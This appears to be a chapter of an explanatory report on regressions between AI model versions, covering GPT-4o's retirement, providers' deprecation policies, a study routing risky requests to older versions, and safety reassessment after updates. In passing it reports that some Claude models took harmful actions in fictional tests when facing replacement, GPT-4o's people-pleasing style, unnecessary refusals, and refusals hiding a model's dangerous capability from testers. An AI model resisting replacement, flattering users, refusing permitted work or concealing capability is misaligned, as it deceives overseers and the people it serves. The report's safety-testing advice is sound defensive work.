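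Warmth isn't a step on any of the capability scales described earlier, so a new version can rank higher on all of them and still lose the warmth that some customers pay for. Not everyone agreed that this was a loss. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style, which is close to the fault OpenAI had corrected in April. Users could disagree about whether a less agreeable successor is a regression or an improvement, so whoever lists the behaviors that must not decline has to decide whose preferences count.

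On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on February 13. The company argued that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 had better personalities and more ways to adjust them, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure probably understates demand among the people who could choose GPT-4o, since it had come back only for subscribers. It also represents a lot of people, 500,000 if ChatGPT had as many daily users as it had weekly users in April 2025.

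OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* records that GPT-5.1, one of the replacements, itself left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, only about four months after its release.

Developers kept access to GPT-4o through the API for longer. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists February 17, 2026, as the shutdown date for chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that pointed to the version used in ChatGPT. Two fixed versions from 2024 remain available until January 14, 2027.

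### How long old versions stay available

A customer can return to an old version only while someone still runs it. The main providers set different limits.

| Provider | Choice of version | Notice | Access to older versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | dated names for fixed versions | at least 6 months for general models and 3 for specialized ones; perhaps 2 weeks for previews | dedicated capacity after shutdown in some cases |
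| Anthropic | a fixed set of weights for each model ID | at least 60 days | Claude Opus 3 only |
| Google Cloud | fixed names, or an alias that moves to the latest stable version | sets a retirement date after the next stable version is out | blocks new users one month before retirement, then everyone |
| Microsoft | stay on one version, move to each new default, or move when the old version expires | at least 2 weeks before a new version becomes the default | previous major version until it retires |

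Google's entry describes its policy as of May 2026, and Microsoft's applies to its standard deployments of OpenAI models.

In Microsoft's system, a deployment fixed to one version stops working when that version retires. One that follows the default keeps working, but its behavior can change on two weeks' notice, which the customer may miss. Upgrading only at expiry gives the customer the most time to prepare, but the switch happens whether or not the new version has passed the customer's tests. Google's moving alias carries the same risk as Microsoft's default. The safest course is to stay on a fixed version, test its successor as soon as it appears, and switch before the old one retires.

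Anthropic's notice periods have become shorter. In 2024, its *Model Deprecations* promised at least six months' notice for most models and said each model would stay available until a stated date at least a year after launch. The current version, *Model deprecations*, promises 60 days' notice. It still lists retirement dates at least a year after launch for the newest models, but calls them tentative. Claude Opus 3 had 189 days between notice and retirement, while Claude Opus 4.5 will have 60, ending on January 22, 2027. The 30-day payment trial in the invented example would take up half of those 60 days.

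OpenAI offers longer notice in principle, but it announced the API shutdown of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 only three months ahead. Its policy allows faster retirement for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement. One thread on its community forum was a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice", and another was a request to keep GPT-4.1 until a replacement behaved the same way.

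Even the customer's saved tests may stop working when the version changes. Claude models from version 4.7 onward reject requests that change the temperature setting, so a test that sets its own temperature returns an error instead of a score. OpenAI set a shutdown date of November 30, 2026, for its evaluation tool and advised customers to move their tests elsewhere. Both changes give customers more reason to keep their own copies of the items, prompts and old answers.

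Developers retire models mainly to free computing capacity. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) estimates that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. It also says that retirement takes away models that users value and stops researchers from comparing old models with new ones. Retirement also poses a safety risk, because some Claude models took harmful actions in fictional tests when they faced replacement and had no other way to respond. Anthropic's most speculative concern is that retirement might affect the models' own welfare.

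Storing weights costs far less than serving them. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It could retest an old version or bring it back, but customers can't switch to a version that nobody is serving. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the one retired model it has kept available so far. Paying users of its chat service can still use Claude Opus 3, and developers can request API access, but Anthropic doesn't promise the same for other models.

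### Sending risky requests back to the old version

A company that can run both versions could use the new one by default and send a request to the old one when a regression seems likely. This requires a way to detect likely regressions before anyone knows the right answer.

Sheng and Lu looked for such signals in six updates of open-weight models with between seven and nine billion parameters. They used two benchmarks each for multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. Five updates were between models of broadly similar ability, but Sheng and Lu treated the sixth, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, separately because the new model was much stronger.

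The losses were large enough to make a good signal valuable. In each of the five ordinary updates, the new version got wrong 25% to 29% of the MMLU-Pro questions that the old version got right. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the share ranged from 5% to 55%. The 55% came from a Mistral update that raised average accuracy by 1.8 points.

Sheng and Lu compared signals that use a single version with signals that use both. The main single-version example is confidence, which is the probability the model gives to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens. One signal that uses both versions is likelihood drift, which measures how much more probable an answer is under one version than under the other. They scored each signal by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen negative flip as riskier than a randomly chosen item without one, so 0.5 is no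 better than guessing.

No signal was best everywhere:

- On multiple-choice questions, the new version's confidence worked best. It scored 0.82 to 0.85 on MMLU-Pro.
- On simpler mathematics, confidence was usually enough.
- On the harder MATH problems, adding likelihood drift to confidence raised the score by 0.055 to 0.079 in three of the five updates, and by almost nothing or less in the other two.
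- On programming, comparing the versions helped most often, but the results are uncertain. HumanEval had only 10 to 17 negative flips per update.

Combining several of the comparison signals rarely beat the best single one.

These scores cover only questions that the old version answered correctly, and in real use nobody knows which questions those are. Across all MMLU-Pro questions, the score for confidence fell to between 0.59 and 0.63, probably because confidence is also low on questions that both versions get wrong, where switching back doesn't help.

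Sheng and Lu then simulated sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old version. Sending a random 10% instead would repair about 10% of the negative flips.

| Update and test | Flips repaired, comparing versions | Flips repaired, using confidence | Change in accuracy, comparing versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 26.7% | 40.0% | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, MBPP (programming) | 30.8% | 15.4% | 0.0 points |
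| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2, HumanEval | 29.4% | 0.0% | +1.8 points |

Comparing versions repaired more than a quarter of the flips in every case, but it clearly improved accuracy in only one. Each request sent back to the older version loses any improvement the new version made on it, and in the first case these losses outweighed the repairs.

The one clear gain is small in absolute terms. The method repaired five of the Gemma update's 17 negative flips on HumanEval. The test has 164 problems, so a gain of 1.8 points is a net improvement of about three problems. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, whereas a company using this method would have to choose a signal in advance.

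Cost is another obstacle. The signal in the Gemma case requires the old version to answer every request and the new version to score each answer, so the company pays to run both models. The signals also require internal data, such as token probabilities, that many commercial APIs don't provide. A simpler rule may be more practical for most customers. If item-by-item tests show that the new version is worse at payments, the company can send all requests involving payments to the old version until the provider retires it.

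### What a regression means for a safety level

Safety assessments are expensive, so developers have a reason to apply the previous version's result to a new version. In 2025, some of their rules allowed this for smaller updates. OpenAI wrote in its account of the GPT-4o update that it checked "potentially frontier models" for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. An ordinary update could therefore reach users without a new assessment of those risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy at the time required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better training methods) or after six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. These triggers may have changed since then.

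Triggers based on size or overall ability make sense if danger grows with general capability. They protect less well against an update that gains one dangerous skill, or loses one safe behavior, while changing little on average. It is safer for a new version to keep the old version's restrictions, such as safeguards against misuse in biology, until tests show that it doesn't need them. The new version still has to be tested even if the old one needed no safeguards.

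A lower score on dangerous tasks isn't enough to justify removing a safeguard, because testers may not have elicited the model's best performance. Suppose the old version attempts 100 hacking tasks and solves 40. The new version refuses 50 of them and solves 30 of the rest. Its score has fallen from 40% to 30%, but its success rate on the tasks it attempts has risen from 40% to 60%. If the refused tasks are no harder than the others, an attacker who gets around the refusals has a more dangerous tool than before.

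Attackers can also try again. A model that succeeds on 30% of attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten, if the attempts are independent. Before concluding that a danger has receded, testers should therefore:

- test a copy of the model without refusal training
- adapt the prompts to the new version
- allow at least the same tools and number of attempts as before
- check whether a short round of retraining brings the skill back

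Safe behavior needs its own regression tests because capability tests don't measure it. The GPT-4o update had generally good results in mathematics, coding and chat, but it raised concerns about mental health, emotional dependence and risky behavior. A useful set of tests would include requests that the model should refuse, long conversations with people in distress, and tasks in which the model must report its own mistakes. It would also include harmless requests that the model should answer, because otherwise a version that refused everything would look safe. In January 2026, OpenAI was still working to reduce unnecessary refusals and preachy replies.

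These tests need a fixed baseline as well as a comparison with the latest version. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol would seem to have lost almost nothing on self-harm if it were compared only with GPT-5.5.
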